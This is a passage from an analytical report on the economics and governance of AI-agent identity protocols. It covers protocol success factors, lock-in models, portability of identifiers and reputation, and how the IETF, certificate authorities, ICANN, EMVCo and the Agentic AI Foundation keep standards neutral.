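
Google could leave XMPP because most of its users would probably not miss their outside contacts, but it couldn't leave email because Gmail users need messages from banks, employers and shops that use other providers. Both protocols had open specifications, so email's protection came from Google's need for the other participants.

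That need may be weaker for agents. Meta's agent and Shopify's merchants can already deal with each other through Personal Agent Protocol, and neither needs a small operator to take part, though the small operator needs them much more. An open protocol would protect small operators better if several large companies depended on it to reach each other's customers, because none of those companies could then easily leave.

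### RFC 5218's success factors

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) uses case studies to identify why protocols succeed. It was written for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF, and published as RFC 5218. It found that a new protocol's success depends mainly on meeting a real need and allowing gradual deployment, so that early adopters benefit before everyone else joins. Protocols also do better when the organisations that do the work are the ones that gain.

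Free code matters more at first than an open process for changing the specification, and good technical design matters surprisingly little. The web had serious design flaws and no open change process when it began to spread. This supports the route Web Bot Auth took, from Cloudflare's products to the IETF. Thaler and Aboba think an open change process becomes important later, once the protocol has succeeded.

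The clearest failure is multicast between networks, which lets a sender transmit one copy of a video stream and has the network duplicate it for many viewers. It had free code, a public specification and an open change process. But every router between the sender and a viewer had to support it, so network companies would have had to pay for changes that mainly benefited the makers of video applications.

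The table shows how the three parts of an agent identity system rate on each factor. The first seven rows concern a protocol's initial success, and the last three concern whether it can grow far beyond its original purpose. The ratings are judgements based on the situation in December 2026.

| Factor | Signing (Web Bot Auth) | Delegation (OAuth token exchange and proposed chains) | Auditing (Kühlewind and Birkholz's design) |
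|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each adopter | Good, except for operators that sites would block | Good inside a company, uncertain between strangers | Poor, because others may gain most from a company's records |
| Gradual deployment | Good | Good between partners, poor across long chains | Poor for a full trail, fair for two companies that exchange copies |
| Free code | Yes | Yes for token exchange, less for chains | For transparency logs, but not for a complete system |
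| Free to use | Apparently | Token exchange apparently, but Reece's patent disclosure leaves doubt about one proposal | Too early to say |
| Public specification | Yes, a draft | A standard for token exchange, drafts for chains | Yes, a draft |
| Open change process | Yes, at the IETF | Yes for token exchange | Not yet, as no working group has adopted it |
| Good technical design | Fair | Fair | Untested |
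| Room for extension | Good | Good | Good |
| No built-in limit on growth | Good | Fair, since a token grows with each agent | Uncertain, since records pile up quickly |
| Threats dealt with | Partly; sites learn of stolen keys slowly | Partly; a relying party must trust the issuer | Partly; it has no defence if every operator colludes |

#### Signing

Signing scores best because a few companies can start without waiting for everyone else. Sites don't have to install anything if a company that filters their traffic checks the signatures. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs requests and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai verify them, although the protocol was still niche on the open web in August. Akamai's support is encouraging because it competes with Cloudflare, which started the protocol.

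The explainer *web-bot-auth* reports that code is freely available in two programming languages. It also describes an early parallel with Gmail's power over email. The draft permits several signature algorithms, but Cloudflare accepts only one, so an operator could follow the draft and still fail Cloudflare's check.

#### Delegation

OAuth, which companies already use, is a good starting point for delegation. *Agent Authorization Got RFC Numbers, and User-Agent Became a Billing Identity* (Lane, 2026) reports that developers were writing token exchange's "actor" entries by hand in August. Lane takes this as a sign of real need, because people rarely do such tedious work for a problem that is merely fashionable.

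The benefits are less certain when a task passes through several companies. If the agency drops part of the delegation chain, the airline gains little from being able to read the rest. According to *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026), the unsolved problem is how the last system in a chain can answer the question "whose token is it?"

#### Auditing

Auditing seems to have the same problem as multicast. An audit trail is complete only if every company in the chain keeps records, but the benefit of keeping them often goes to someone else. In the flight booking example, the agency would pay to store the record that proves it owes the traveller a refund.

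Thaler and Aboba mention two possible remedies. Engineers can narrow a protocol to the uses where it is easiest to succeed, such as large payments between two companies that already deal with each other. Governments can change the incentives, for example by making the sender of a mistaken order liable unless its records show it was not at fault.

### The danger of choosing famous cases

These ratings are weak predictors because they are based on cases whose outcomes were already known. Thaler and Aboba say they included only enough case studies to justify their conclusions. The four contests above are also famous, and many open protocols failed without anyone writing their history.

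A protocol's success or failure is easy to explain afterwards. Russell blames OSI's failure on its openness, but if OSI had won, a historian could have credited the same openness with bringing so many companies together. Jakobs points out that studies of other standards battles stress the value of strong allies, and on that basis X.400 should have won.

A fairer test would list every networking protocol proposed in, say, 2005, rate how open each was at the time, and count how many came into wide use. Most would probably have failed, open or closed, so the result would depend on the difference between the two failure rates. Four contests can show that openness doesn't guarantee success, but not how much it improves the odds.

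### What people are adopting now

Companies have announced agent protocols faster than anyone can adopt them. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists at least eight and quotes an analyst who calls this a "land grab". Two have pulled ahead, both for jobs other than identity. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents hand work to each other. In September 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

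Identity is less settled. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared package downloads, programming activity and GitHub stars (bookmarks on a site where developers share code) as of 19 November 2026. It found that the most heavily announced specifications were often not the most used. Web Bot Auth had the most downloads among identity projects, ahead of those using DIDs, but it doesn't handle delegation.

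Edwards runs two companies, Authrty and cheqd, and cheqd provides infrastructure for DIDs. His report that Web Bot Auth is ahead goes against his commercial interest, which makes it more believable. His claim that no protocol has yet won in identity or delegation suits that interest better, although Trent reaches a similar view.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. One developer's automated tests can download the same package hundreds of times a day, while Cloudflare can install a program once and use it to check requests to millions of sites. Personal Agent Protocol could reach every Shopify merchant with very few downloads.

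Comparing download counts for MCP can be misleading. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* gives Anthropic's count of 97 million monthly downloads in December 2025 for the software kits that developers use to build with MCP. A year later, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) counted 99 million downloads over 30 days for packages that connect agents to particular tools. These figures count different software, so the small difference between them doesn't show that MCP barely grew.

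Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' agents called tools through MCP 98 times as often in August as in January. The foundation promotes MCP, its figure covers only one company's product, and it doesn't give the starting number. Still, tool calls are a more direct measure of use than downloads.

Use of a protocol can also be concentrated in a few services even when anyone can offer one. AgentMarketIndex found more than 78,000 MCP servers and could measure downloads for about 24,800 of them. Ten servers accounted for about 65% of the measured downloads.

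### An observation that would show the direction

Web Bot Auth appeared in May 2025, and Thaler and Aboba advise waiting five to ten years before calling a typical protocol a failure. More downloads wouldn't show whether Web Bot Auth was becoming like email or like Facebook Login, because an open format could be widely used in either case. Seeing how a newcomer fares would be more informative.

Every few months, researchers could send the same harmless agent to 1,000 websites in three ways: unsigned, with a valid signature from a new operator that is on nobody's list, and with a signature from an operator on Cloudflare's list. They would count how many sites let it complete a simple task, such as looking up a price.

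Suppose the unsigned agent succeeds at 600 sites and the listed one at 900. If the new operator succeeds at 850, its signature is getting it access without a large company's approval, much as a new mail server can still reach most people if it follows the rules. If it succeeds at only 620, the list matters far more than the protocol, and agent identity is becoming more like Facebook Login, which one company controls.

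## How users and services become locked in to an identity system

Suppose the booking agency has used one company's identity system for three years and the company doubles its fee. If moving to a cheaper rival would cost the agency more than it would save, the agency is what economists call locked in, and it will keep paying the company, even at the higher fee.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) attributes lock-in to network effects and switching costs. A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it, as a credential does for the agency when more airlines check it. A switching cost is whatever a customer loses by changing supplier, such as three years of good reputation. Because of network effects, the agency would favor the most popular system even if it were choosing for the first time. Once it had built a reputation there, switching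 costs would keep it from moving to a rival that became equally popular.

### How a worse scheme can win

Expectations alone can make one system dominant. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) showed that if customers expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and the firm will dominate. An early lead can also make a system dominant.

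Suppose an open identity scheme is worth 10 to an operator when nobody else uses it, and a closed one is worth 8. Each adopter makes a scheme worth 0.1 more to everyone in it. The closed scheme started first and has 30 adopters.

| Adopters so far | Closed scheme, if all of them chose it | Open scheme, if nobody chose it | Open scheme, if all of them had chosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
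| 30 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| 60 | 14 | 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 18 | 10 | 20 |

The next operator would get a value of 11 from the closed scheme and 10 from the open one, so it joins the closed scheme. That raises the closed scheme's value to 11.1, which gives the operator after that even more reason to join. When 100 operators have joined, each gets 18, although each would have got 20 if they had all joined the open scheme.

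Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, explained how chance can produce such a lead. Suppose half of all operators prefer the open scheme by 2, half prefer the closed one by 2, and they arrive in random order. At first they follow their own preferences, so the lead goes back and forth like a running tally of coin tosses. Once either scheme leads by more than 20 adopters, every new operator joins it, whichever scheme they would otherwise prefer. This threshold is the difference in basic value divided by the value each adopter adds, here 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*). If neither scheme starts ahead, each is equally likely to win. A head start of seven adopters would raise the closed scheme's chance to about two in three.

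Subsidies can fail to break lock-in, or break it and leave everyone worse off. Arthur warned that small subsidies achieve nothing once a market has locked in, while large ones can drive out the leader. In the example with 30 early adopters, paying each newcomer 0.5 to join the open scheme would persuade nobody. Paying slightly more than 1 would work, and after 11 newcomers had joined, the open scheme would attract others without a subsidy. But if 70 newcomers joined it, they would get 17 each and the 30 early adopters would get 11 each, so all 100 would be worse off than if they had shared the closed scheme.

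The operators get 20 each only if the early adopters move too. If each early adopter would lose 3 by moving, they will refuse, because they would gain only 2. Yet the 100 operators together would gain 200 and lose 90. The newcomers could compensate the early adopters, but somebody would have to organise the compensation.

Operators who all want to switch identity systems may still wait for each other. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that this needn't happen if each operator knows that the others want to switch, because the first can move and count on the rest to follow. If operators are unsure whether the others want to switch, they may all stay where they are.

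### What changes when the schemes interoperate

Now suppose that sites can check both kinds of credential, so every adopter counts towards the value of both schemes. With the same 30 early adopters, the open scheme is worth 13 and the closed one 11, so newcomers choose the open scheme without a subsidy. After 70 have joined, they get 20 each and the early adopters get 18, which is what the early adopters would get if everyone had joined the closed scheme. An early adopter will switch if doing so costs it less than 2.

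The open scheme wins in this example because it is better by assumption. If a worse open scheme had the early lead, interoperability would help a better closed one overtake it.

The owner of the larger scheme may not want to interoperate with a smaller one. If 90 airlines check one credential and ten others check another, connecting the two schemes gives users of the larger one ten more airlines and users of the smaller one 90 more. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when society would lose from it. Farrell and Klemperer describe how the dominant Bell telephone company refused to connect its network to those of small local rivals.

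A smaller firm can more easily make its product compatible with a larger firm's if it doesn't need permission. Any firm can veto a joint standard, but one firm can build an adapter by itself, as Honeywell did in the 1960s when it wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. Katz and Shapiro point out that strict patent and copyright laws can make such adapters impossible without the larger firm's consent. A site can build something like an adapter for agent identity by loading several public lists of recognised agents, but it can't load a list that a card network keeps private.

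An operator can also join several systems at once, which Farrell and Simcoe (2011) list as one way to achieve compatibility. Some early telephone customers, for example, subscribed to both Bell and a local rival. Using two credentials is easier for software than keeping two telephones was for an office, but a small operator would still struggle to join ten systems.

### How common is harmful lock-in?

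In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that such models leave out what people do to avoid bad outcomes. They also don't count every regretted choice as a market failure. If nobody could have known that the closed scheme would turn out worse, operators who chose it made the best decision available. Liebowitz and Margolis see a market failure only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that another choice was better, and a practical way to reach the better result went unused.

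They think this is rare because adopters can look ahead and owners can invest. An operator that expects 100 others to join the open scheme has good reason to join while it is still worth only 10. The owner of a better technology can also pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. They take an example from Arthur in which option A is worth 10 to its first adopter and option B only 4, but B becomes better once enough people use it. They calculate that with 100 expected adopters, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 to attract them and A's owner only 1,450, so B should win.

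In the worked example, the open scheme would lose even if the newcomers had foresight. If all 70 agreed to join it, they would get 17 each instead of the 18 they would get in the closed scheme, because the first 30 operators are already in the closed one. Nobody owns an open protocol, so nobody can charge later adopters to recover an early subsidy. It therefore needs a sponsor with some other reason to pay, as the US military had with TCP/IP and Cloudflare has with Web Bot Auth.

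#### The keyboard dispute

Economists have argued about lock-in for decades using the example of the typewriter keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout had won partly by accident, and that typists still used it although August Dvorak's layout, patented in 1936, was better. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) argued that no one had shown QWERTY to be much worse.

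The strongest claims for Dvorak's layout came from a US Navy experiment in 1944. Fourteen typists who retrained on it became 75% faster, while 18 who practised on QWERTY became 28% faster. But Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) points out that the experimenters measured the two groups' speeds differently, which reduced QWERTY's apparent gain. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

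QWERTY also suited the machines of its time. The metal arms of early typewriters tended to jam when a typist used neighbouring arms in quick succession. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would have caused this 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout.

That is good evidence against the idea that QWERTY won by accident, but it doesn't explain why people kept the layout after jamming stopped being a problem. Farrell and Klemperer suggest a way to estimate how much compatibility matters. If QWERTY is 5% slower and typists spend a fifth of their working time typing, people who learn it today give up about 1% of their earnings to use the same keyboard as everyone else.

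Laboratory experiments haven't settled the matter either. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes Hossain and Morgan, who ran 60 rounds of competition between two platforms and never saw their subjects get stuck on the worse one, even when it had a head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012) got the same result, but it disappeared when they raised some payoffs, a change that seemingly shouldn't have mattered.

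Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition can sometimes compensate customers in advance. A provider that expects to overcharge an agency by €5,000 once it is locked in might first offer it €5,000 of free service. They still think switching costs usually raise prices and firms probably choose incompatibility too often. They advise regulators to look closely when a powerful firm makes it hard for customers to leave even though compatibility would cost the firm no more. This seems a reasonable rule for identity systems too, and it doesn't require a regulator to decide which system is best.

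### What an operator needs to take along

The booking agency may want to take its identifier, keys, reputation, audit history and permissions to a new provider. Each can be difficult to move, and making it easy to move also creates risks.

#### The identifier

The agency is safest with a name that it controls. It can keep agency.example when it changes providers, but if its agent is called agency.provider.example, the name belongs to the provider. If the agency leaves, the old provider would have to publish a signed notice giving the agent's new name, and keep it online for as long as sites might look up the old one. The provider has little reason to do this for a former customer unless a contract or law requires it.

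Easy transfers also help thieves. Criminals already move victims' telephone numbers to their own phones to receive security codes from banks. Someone who took over the agency's name in this way could book tickets on its credit. A transfer should require approval with the agency's existing key, followed by a short delay in which the agency can object.

#### The keys

The agency should use its old private key to introduce a new one, as in DNSid, and then withdraw the old one. It should not move private keys that its provider has held, because the provider can't prove that it has deleted its copies and might still be able to sign as the agency.

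This fails if only the provider can use the old key and the provider refuses to sign. The agency can prepare for that by registering a recovery key on the first day and storing it away from the provider. It also needs a dated list of its old public keys so that others can still check the records it signed before the move.

#### The reputation

A provider might rate the agency 87 out of 100, but this means little to another company that calculates its scores differently. The evidence behind the score is more useful, because a new provider could use it to make its own judgement. Sites could sign statements that, for instance, the agency made 20,000 bookings in a year, that 40 led to complaints, and that it settled 35 of those.

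If the agency could choose which statements to take, it would take the records of its bookings and omit the complaints. Each statement should therefore cover a whole period, and the new provider should ask for any that are missing. These measures won't stop a dishonest operator from abandoning its identifier and starting again as a newcomer. Sites can discourage this by giving newcomers low spending limits at first, but the limits will also restrict honest newcomers.

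A fraudster could also buy an agency with a spotless record. Sites should treat a change of owner as a partial fresh start, so they need to know when one happens. A false complaint may do more damage if it follows an agency everywhere, so agencies need a way to challenge complaints, and old complaints should expire.

Airlines offer a precedent for regulating rewards that customers lose by leaving. Farrell and Klemperer describe how Sweden's competition authority ordered Scandinavian Airlines to change its frequent-flyer programme from October 2001, after arguing that the programme kept out rivals that flew only one or a few routes. A reputation that counts with only one provider could also keep out rivals.

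#### The audit history

When the agency changes providers, it should copy its records to the new provider and leave the originals with the old one. Otherwise, it could switch shortly after selling the wrong ticket and lose the evidence. Both providers should keep the records for as long as a customer can make a claim.

The copy must include the log receipts and any random values the agency added before hashing, or auditors can't check it. If the agency had its own log, the new provider can recalculate the top hash from all the entries, and a missing entry will change the result. If the agency shared a log with other companies, receipts can prove that each copied entry is genuine but not that the agency copied them all. Every additional copy gives intruders another place to look for travellers' names and destinations.

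#### The permissions

A traveller who changes assistants may have to sign in again at 20 airlines and shops. The old assistant could export a list of what she had allowed, such as "view bookings" at one airline and "spend up to €200" at another, but each company would still have to issue a new token to the new assistant.

Transferring the old tokens would be dangerous, because she gave those permissions to a particular agent and might not trust its replacement as much. But making her answer 20 separate requests would encourage the careless approvals that NIST warns about. A sensible compromise would let her approve at once all the permissions to view information, but confirm each permission to spend money separately.

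### Evidence from telephone numbers

Telephone companies once had a similar hold over their customers, who lost their numbers if they left. Regulators in many countries have since required companies to let customers keep their numbers. Mobile customers in the United States gained this right in November 2003. A neutral administrator there runs a shared database that records which network serves each transferred number, and other companies use it to direct calls. Britain has instead relied on the original network to forward calls, so customers still depend on the company they left. EU law requires companies to activate a transferred number within one working day of the agreed date.

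Letting American businesses keep their toll-free numbers when they changed telephone companies seems to have lowered prices. Businesses print these numbers in their advertisements and are reluctant to change them. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study by Viard, which found that switching costs fell substantially after the change and that the largest telephone company cut its prices substantially. The American mobile industry strongly resisted a similar rule.

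Later research on mobile phones is more mixed. The economist Minjung Park found that after number portability was introduced, American prices fell by about 1% for the smallest calling plans and about 7% for the largest. Sean Lyons compared countries and found that portability lowered prices and led more customers to switch where transfers took no more than about five days, but not where they took longer. An identity provider that technically lets operators leave, but takes six weeks to transfer their records, could therefore keep most of its hold on them.

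Telephone numbers are an easier case, though, because only the identifier has to move. Telephone companies also have to connect calls to a transferred number, whereas an airline can refuse an agent that has moved, even if its whole record moves with it. Where operators use their own domain names, the internet's domain name system already provides many of the shared database's functions.

### What EU switching rules cover

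The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to change providers. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice, and normally has 30 days after that to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, it can't charge for switching. It must hand over the data that the customer supplied or generated by using the service, but it may withhold its own trade secrets.

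The Act doesn't mention agent identity. If the agency ran its agent on a cloud service, the rules would probably apply as follows:

| What the agency wants to take | What the cloud provider would probably have to hand over | What the agency might still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The agency's own settings for a domain it controls | A name under the provider's domain |
| Keys | Perhaps keys that the agency supplied | Keys that the provider's hardware can't release |
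| Reputation | Data about the agency's own activity | The provider's score, if it counts as a trade secret |
| Audit history | Logs generated by the agency's use of the service | Records held by other companies |
| Permissions | Access settings, which the Act's preamble mentions | Tokens from airlines and other sites, which don't have to issue new ones |

The Act would help the agency much less with a list like Cloudflare's. The agency doesn't buy computing from Cloudflare when it applies to join the list, so it probably isn't a customer with a right to switch. Even if it were, the Act doesn't require other companies to add the agency to their lists.

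EU data protection law separately gives an individual traveller the right to receive, in a machine-readable format, the personal data she has given a company. That data might include her instructions to an assistant, but the right wouldn't make an airline accept a new assistant if she switched. An operator would therefore do well to negotiate forwarding, key handover and access to its records before it joins a system, while the provider still wants its business.

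## Which governance arrangements have kept standards neutral

An operator can negotiate good exit terms and still suffer if the people who control a standard later change it to suit one of its rivals. A standard stays neutral as long as no company can use its place in the governing body to put competitors at a disadvantage. Six questions help to test whether a body can keep a standard neutral:

1. Who may take part in the discussions?
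2. Who makes the decisions?
3. Who holds the patents and trademarks? A patent holder may be able to charge for use of the standard, and a trademark holder can decide who may use its name.
4. Who runs the registry?
5. Who pays for the work?
6. How can others remove a party that abuses its place?

### The IETF

Anyone can join an IETF mailing list, comment on a draft or attend a meeting, and participants formally speak for themselves, not their employers. The July 2026 meeting in Vienna had 1,224 participants on site and 555 online (IETF, 2026).

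The chairs of an IETF working group settle technical questions by looking for "rough consensus" rather than counting votes. Rough consensus means the group has considered every serious objection and has a good answer to it, even if the objector disagrees. One engineer with a sound objection can therefore hold up a draft that a hundred colleagues support, and a company gains little by sending a hundred employees to repeat the same opinion.

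At a session on agent protocols in Vienna, participants favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51 on a show of hands, but opposed its proposed scope by 124 to 38, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). Neither result counted as a binding vote, because the IETF confirms consensus on a mailing list, where people who missed the meeting can still object.

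The IETF's leaders can overrule a working group, so it matters who picks them. Each year the IETF chooses its leaders through a committee of ten volunteers drawn at random from its experienced participants, with no more than two from the same employer. A company would struggle to pack that committee. Anyone who thinks a chair has ignored an objection can appeal to the leadership, and then to a separate board.

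The IETF's patent rule is weaker. It requires participants who know of a relevant patent belonging to themselves, their employer or their sponsor to disclose it or stay out of the discussion, but it doesn't require the owner to let others use the patent for free. In 2004 a working group tried to combine SPF, a method for checking email senders, with a similar design from Microsoft. Microsoft disclosed under the rule that it had applied for patents, and open-source projects such as Apache and Debian rejected its licence terms. The IETF closed the group that September without a standard.

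Open participation also takes time, especially when companies have money at stake. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe examined why IETF standards took longer to finish between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. He estimated how many participants came from companies from their email addresses, and found that standards took longer where companies were more heavily represented.

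Harder topics might attract more companies and also take longer, so Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes only for information or as experiments. Companies have less reason to fight over these documents, and the documents' delays didn't grow in the same way with company participation. This makes commercial conflict a likely cause of the slowdown, though other differences between the two kinds of document could also explain it.

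Delay favors companies that already have a product, because they keep signing up customers while a working group argues. Cloudflare's list of signed agents was open for a year before the IETF group adopted a Web Bot Auth draft.

The IETF funds most of its work with meeting fees and money from sponsors and the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, but funders get no vote in return. An affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, keeps the registries of names and numbers that IETF protocols use. It does so under an agreement that the IETF can end with six months' notice, and the IETF can then appoint somebody else.

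### Web certificates

Browser makers have much more power over the organisations that issue web certificates than the IETF has over anyone. Issuers and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, where a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the issuers voting and more than half of the browser makers. But each browser maker decides for itself which issuers its browser will trust. In 2019 most issuers voted against limiting certificates to about 13 months. A few months later, Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates that lasted longer, and the issuers had to comply.

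That power was useful in 2011, after intruders broke into DigiNotar. The company discovered the break-in on 19 July but told neither the public nor the browser makers. It cancelled the false certificates it could find but missed one for Google. On 28 August, a Chrome user in Iran asked on a Google help forum why he was getting a security warning. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar wasn't on its built-in list of the issuers that Google used.

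Browser makers dropped the certificate authority DigiNotar within days of learning that a fraudulent Google certificate had been issued in its name, and it went bankrupt in September 2011. DigiNotar had passed its audits, so formal supervision had failed to protect users. Chrome warned users about the certificate because its built-in list specified which authorities could vouch for Google's sites. An attack on visitors to a website without an entry in that list would have triggered no such warning and might have continued for much longer.

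Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, which puts certificates in public logs. Since April 2018 Chrome has required this for all new certificates, so issuers no longer control the only record of what they have issued, and domain owners can look for certificates that somebody else obtained for their domains.

The logs helped outsiders catch a much larger issuer, Symantec, which accounted for about 30% of valid web certificates in 2015. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found certificates in the logs that the domains' owners had not authorised. Google's staff concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise the issuing of at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec put the number of faulty ones at 127. Dropping Symantec overnight would have broken a large part of the web, so Chrome withdrew its trust in stages, finishing in October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate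 business to a competitor, DigiCert. Chrome also stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established issuer, in November 2024.

Public logs of certificates do little good unless someone checks them. In 2024 and 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina produced twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them for more than a year, even though it monitors logs for its customers.

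Browser makers aren't neutral, since Google makes the most popular browser and also issues certificates, so it can make its browser stop trusting competing issuers. Its decisions are still easier to challenge than a private decision by Cloudflare to drop an agent, because the certificates are public and browser makers generally publish their rules and reasons. Mozilla also examined the complaints against Symantec and Entrust and withdrew trust from both. The EU's Article 45 rules would make it harder to remove some state-approved issuers.

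### ICANN and the .org sale

In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, to the investment firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. More than ten million websites had .org names, many of them belonging to charities. An organisation can choose another domain ending when it starts, but switching later would mean losing links, email addresses and public recognition.

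Ethos promised to limit price rises to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still have let the price more than double (1.1⁸ = 2.14). It also promised a council to protect free expression. Critics doubted the council's independence and said the new company would have $360 million of debt, which customers would in effect have to repay.

ICANN could intervene because its contract with Public Interest Registry required its consent to a change of control. Hundreds of non-profit organisations campaigned against the registry's sale, and California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN as a Californian charity, urged it to refuse consent. ICANN's board refused on 30 April 2020, citing the debt and the registry's change from a non-profit to a company that would have to serve its investors.

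ICANN deserves only part of the credit. In June 2019 it had removed the limit on .org prices, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. An independent panel later found that ICANN had broken its own transparency rules in doing so. A consent clause and pressure from a public official protected .org's customers where an open consultation had not.

The seller was also a non-profit committed to an open internet, and it depended on .org for most of its income. A registry owner's promise to act in the public interest is therefore weak protection if the owner can sell the registry.

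ICANN's board includes people chosen by several groups, such as registries, internet address organisations and ordinary users. Since 2016 those groups have been able to remove directors. But registries and registrars, whose behaviour ICANN oversees, supply nearly all of its money.

### EMVCo

EMVCo maintains the specifications that let a chip card from one bank work in almost any shop's terminal. Europay, Mastercard and Visa set it up in 1999, and six card networks now own it in equal shares: American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. Banks, shops and technology companies can pay to see drafts and give advice as associates, but only the owners make decisions.

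Anyone can implement the chip specifications without paying a royalty. But each card network keeps its own root keys and decides which banks may issue cards under its name. A new network could copy the chip technology perfectly and still have no terminals that hold its key.

EMVCo's shared ownership has lasted more than 25 years and produced a standard that works worldwide. It stops Visa from changing the specification just to hurt Mastercard, because Mastercard has to agree, but it doesn't protect companies that compete with all six owners. American merchants and smaller debit networks have long complained that EMVCo's designs make it harder to send payments over cheaper networks.

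A standard's owners can also make adoption worthwhile through rules outside the specification. In October 2015, the big card networks in the United States began to require the shop or the bank, whichever had not adopted chip technology, to pay for certain counterfeit-card fraud. This gave shops a strong reason to install terminals that met the standard, even though they had no vote on it.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

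The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects for companies, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) on 9 December 2025. It now holds the agent protocols MCP and A2A. Its membership terms, as published by the Agentic AI Foundation, give companies influence according to what they pay:

| Tier | Yearly fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Place in the governance |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, limited to eight members and full | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
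| Gold | $200,000 | May stand for a board seat that the tier shares |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | May join, propose and chair working groups, and nominate people to committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | May propose working groups, but has no vote or board seat |

A company with fewer than 100 employees that isn't already in the Linux Foundation pays $10,000 a year for both memberships. That might be affordable for a funded start-up but not for a person who runs an agent at home.

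AAIF's Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Technical Committee consists of one representative from each, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley works for Amazon Web Services and chairs the Governing Board. In January an executive from Shopify joined the board to represent the Gold members.

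A project can join the Agentic AI Foundation only if more than half of the whole Technical Committee votes for it and the board then approves it, according to the foundation's *project proposals*. The committee has eight members, so any four can block a rival protocol. The foundation had 190 members by May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), so about 4% of them held every vote on the committee.

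MCP's existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions when it joined the foundation, and its lead maintainers, who came from Anthropic, could veto the others' decisions. Anyone could propose a change without being a member. In February, Nalley said formal rules for changing MCP were still to come. A2A already had its own steering committee and had been a Linux Foundation project since June 2025. Trent points out that its move to the new foundation in September therefore did not change who owned the specification.

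Whoever owns the name can also stop others from presenting a different version as the official one. According to TrademarkDir's *AGENTIC AI FOUNDATION Trademark*, the Linux Foundation applied for the "Agentic AI Foundation" trademark on 2 October 2025, more than two months before it announced the foundation. An AI company that leaves the foundation therefore cannot take the name with it.

Nalley's best evidence that the arrangement works is MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, which he attributes to the move to neutral governance. Cooperation between such fierce competitors is a good sign, but they might well have cooperated anyway, since OpenAI had adopted MCP in March 2025, nine months before the foundation existed.

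Members have not always found it easy to take part. After many conversations with them, Pineda (2026) wrote in *A Stronger Voice*, on the foundation's own website, that the route to contributing "stayed foggy". Some of this may be ordinary confusion in a new organisation. There are signs of improvement. In February the working groups' chairs came from the Platinum and Gold tiers, but Silver members have since become eligible to chair them. Anyone can also watch the Technical Committee's meetings.

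The foundation is more like EMVCo than like the IETF. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can restrain each other, but a small operator has to hope that some of their interests match its own. This may soon matter to the booking agency, because one of the foundation's working groups deals with identity and trust.

### How the five compare

| Question | IETF | Web certificates | ICANN | EMVCo | Agentic AI Foundation |
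|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part? | Anyone | Issuers and browser makers vote; others can follow and comment | Anyone can comment | Paying associates advise | Members; anyone can watch the Technical Committee |
| Who decides? | Chairs and leaders, by rough consensus | Each browser maker, in the end | A board that several groups choose | Six owners | Mainly eight companies; each protocol also has maintainers |
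| Who holds patents and names? | Participants must disclose patents; a trust holds the IETF's name | Forum members generally license essential patents free | Matters little for .org | EMVCo owns the name and charges no royalty for the chip specifications | Open-source licences; the Linux Foundation applied for the name |
| Who runs the registry? | An ICANN affiliate, which the IETF can replace | Each browser maker keeps a list of issuers | Public Interest Registry, under contract | Each card network | The MCP project lists tools, and others can run their own lists |
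| Who pays? | Meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society | Browser makers; issuers pay for their audits | Registries and registrars | Owners and associates | Members, by tier |
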